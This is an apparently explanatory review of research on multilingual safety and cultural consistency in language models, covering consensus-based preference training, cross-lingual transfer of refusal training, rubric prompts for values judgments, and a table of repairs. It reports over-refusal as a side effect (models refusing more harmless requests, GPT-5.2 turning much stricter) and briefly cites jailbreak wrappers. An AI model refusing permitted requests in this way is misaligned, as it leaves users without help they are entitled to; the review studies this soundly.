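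*Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen, 2026) presents C-3PO, a method that avoids using English as the standard. It was developed for cases in which the prompt language overrides what a user has said about their identity. For example, a model might name Shakespeare when a British user asks about literature in English, but Cervantes when the same user asks in Spanish.

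C-3PO first has the model answer the same multiple-choice question in eight languages, with no country named. The most common answer across the languages becomes the preferred one, as long as it appears in at least two languages and isn't tied with another. In languages where the model gave a different valid answer, training lowers the probability of that answer, and in the rest it lowers the probability of a randomly chosen alternative. The method also balances the data so that languages where the model's answers often differ from the preferred one don't dominate training.

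Resck and colleagues measured agreement between languages with a form of Fleiss' kappa that treats the eight languages as raters. The kappa for repeated refusals instead measures agreement among answers in the same language.

| Model | Agreement before | Agreement after | Match with the user's stated country, before | Match after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.31 | 0.41 | 42.4% | 43.2% |
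| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.41 | 0.48 | 49.9% | 43.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.58 | 0.66 | 58.4% | 55.9% |

The models' answers became more consistent across languages, but did not reliably suit the user's stated country. A model that gives a Mexican user the typical American answer in all eight languages would be perfectly consistent and still be wrong for that user. Llama's score for knowledge of the eight countries' cultures also fell from 69.8% to 62.0%, though a variant with a less rigid consensus rule recovered most of Llama's losses.

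Resck and colleagues found that agreement fell as they added lower-resource languages to the comparison, and rose when they added languages in the opposite order. They call this an association rather than an effect of scarce data, because the languages also differ in script, family, region and translation quality. They didn't repeat identical prompts to test whether answers within each language became less consistent.

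They also warn that consistency training could suppress legitimate cultural differences. They recommend using it only where the user's stated identity defines the expected culture, and checking afterwards whether training has shifted the model toward any country's answers. In their tests, no country's share of the answers changed by more than 1.2 percentage points.

### How much data, and how far the gains spread

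A few thousand examples can lower the average harmful-reply rate when the model already knows the language reasonably well. Krasnodębska and colleagues' 2,889 English pairs reduced the smaller Llama's rate from 59.4% to 2.5% across 12 languages. Bu and colleagues used 2,835 prompts. Neuwinger and colleagues used about 72,000 harmful and harmless safety examples for Llama and Olmo, or roughly 1,600 per language if they were evenly divided. None of these studies increased the number of examples in one language while keeping everything else fixed, so they can't show how many are enough.

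Safety gains often extend to languages that the training left out. Neuwinger and colleagues tested 16 such languages and found that Llama's average rate of unsafe replies fell from 16.0% to 2.1%, almost the same drop as in the training languages. Bu and colleagues found a similar effect in five languages outside their training set, where the rate was 3.6% with English training alone and 0.5% with the added loss.

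Some languages improved little or got worse, however, which the averages do not show. Apertus's rate in Zulu, which was not in its training data, fell only from 12.4% to 9.7%. Olmo's rate in Amharic rose from 5.8% to 23.1%, although the training data included Amharic. Olmo may have been unable to write much usable Amharic before training and then learned enough to give harmful answers, but the study did not test this.

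Transfer can also come from a model learning to refuse more requests of every kind. Neuwinger and colleagues tested a public version of Llama that Krasnodębska and colleagues had trained on their European data. The retrained model gave no unsafe replies in Bengali, Swahili or Javanese, compared with an average of 4.3% for the ordinary version. But its training data contained no harmless prompts, and there is no figure for how often it refuses them.

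### A rubric instead of more training

Written instructions can also reduce differences between languages without changing the model. *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asked ten models to judge whether answers on public issues expressed appropriate values, using 4,750 question-and-answer pairs in 14 languages. One prompt only defined appropriate values. The other gave a rubric of separate checks, such as whether an answer respected local laws and sensitivities, and failing any check made the answer inappropriate.

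With the rubric, the average accuracy of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro across the 14 languages rose from 71.3% to 81.3%, and the gap between its best and worst languages narrowed from 16.29 to 10.57 percentage points. The gap narrowed for seven of the ten models but widened for Qwen-3.5-Plus, Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5.1.

The rubric improved Gemini's overall accuracy mostly by making it more willing to call an answer inappropriate. Its accuracy rose from 60.0% to 83.4% on inappropriate answers and fell from 91.9% to 77.7% on appropriate ones. Overall accuracy rose because about two-thirds of the answers were inappropriate. These figures give a *d*′ of about 1.7 both with and without the rubric, so Gemini hardly improved at telling the two kinds apart. GPT-5.2 shifted much further the same way, and its accuracy on appropriate answers fell from 92.3% to 36.9%.

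The questions also differed between languages, so the range partly reflects how hard each set was. Chen and colleagues tested how models judge existing answers, which may differ from how they answer users. Trying a rubric is still much cheaper than collecting new training data, and developers can revise the rubric if it makes a model too strict.

### Matching the repair to the problem

The matches in this table are inferences from separate experiments, since none of these studies diagnosed each problem first and then compared repairs.

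| Problem | Suggested repair | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Steady answers around the wrong average | Local examples of both harmful and harmless requests | Good for refusals, with losses in some other abilities |
| Languages differ where they should agree | Training for agreement | Good for refusals, but possibly at the cost of refusing harmless requests |
| Decisions change with the wording | Several wordings of each prompt with the same intended decision | Partial, from jailbreak wrappers |
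| Decisions change between identical attempts | Repeated-answer checks, then training on the conflicts | Untested, though Neuwinger and colleagues' preference stage works this way |
| The model does not understand the language | Better pretraining in that language | Weak, because the one direct test found only a small gain |

Strengthening the model's internal harmfulness signal might also help correct a wrong average, as might relabeling unfamiliar training examples so that the model's default answer is safer.

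The right fix for the parent in Mombasa who asks in Swahili which medicines are dangerous depends on how the model responds over repeated attempts. If every reply leaves out a crisis line, the developer should add Swahili examples that include a Kenyan number, because a translated American example could train the model to give a number that does not work in Kenya. If the model can barely interpret the question, more refusal examples may only train it to turn the parent away, so the developer should improve its Swahili first.

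If two replies in ten give lethal quantities, the developer should collect the conflicting replies, train the model to prefer the safe ones, and then ask the question many more times than before. Suppose the training cuts the failure rate from 20% to 2%. Ten attempts would all look safe about 82% of the time, and the developer would need 149 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.
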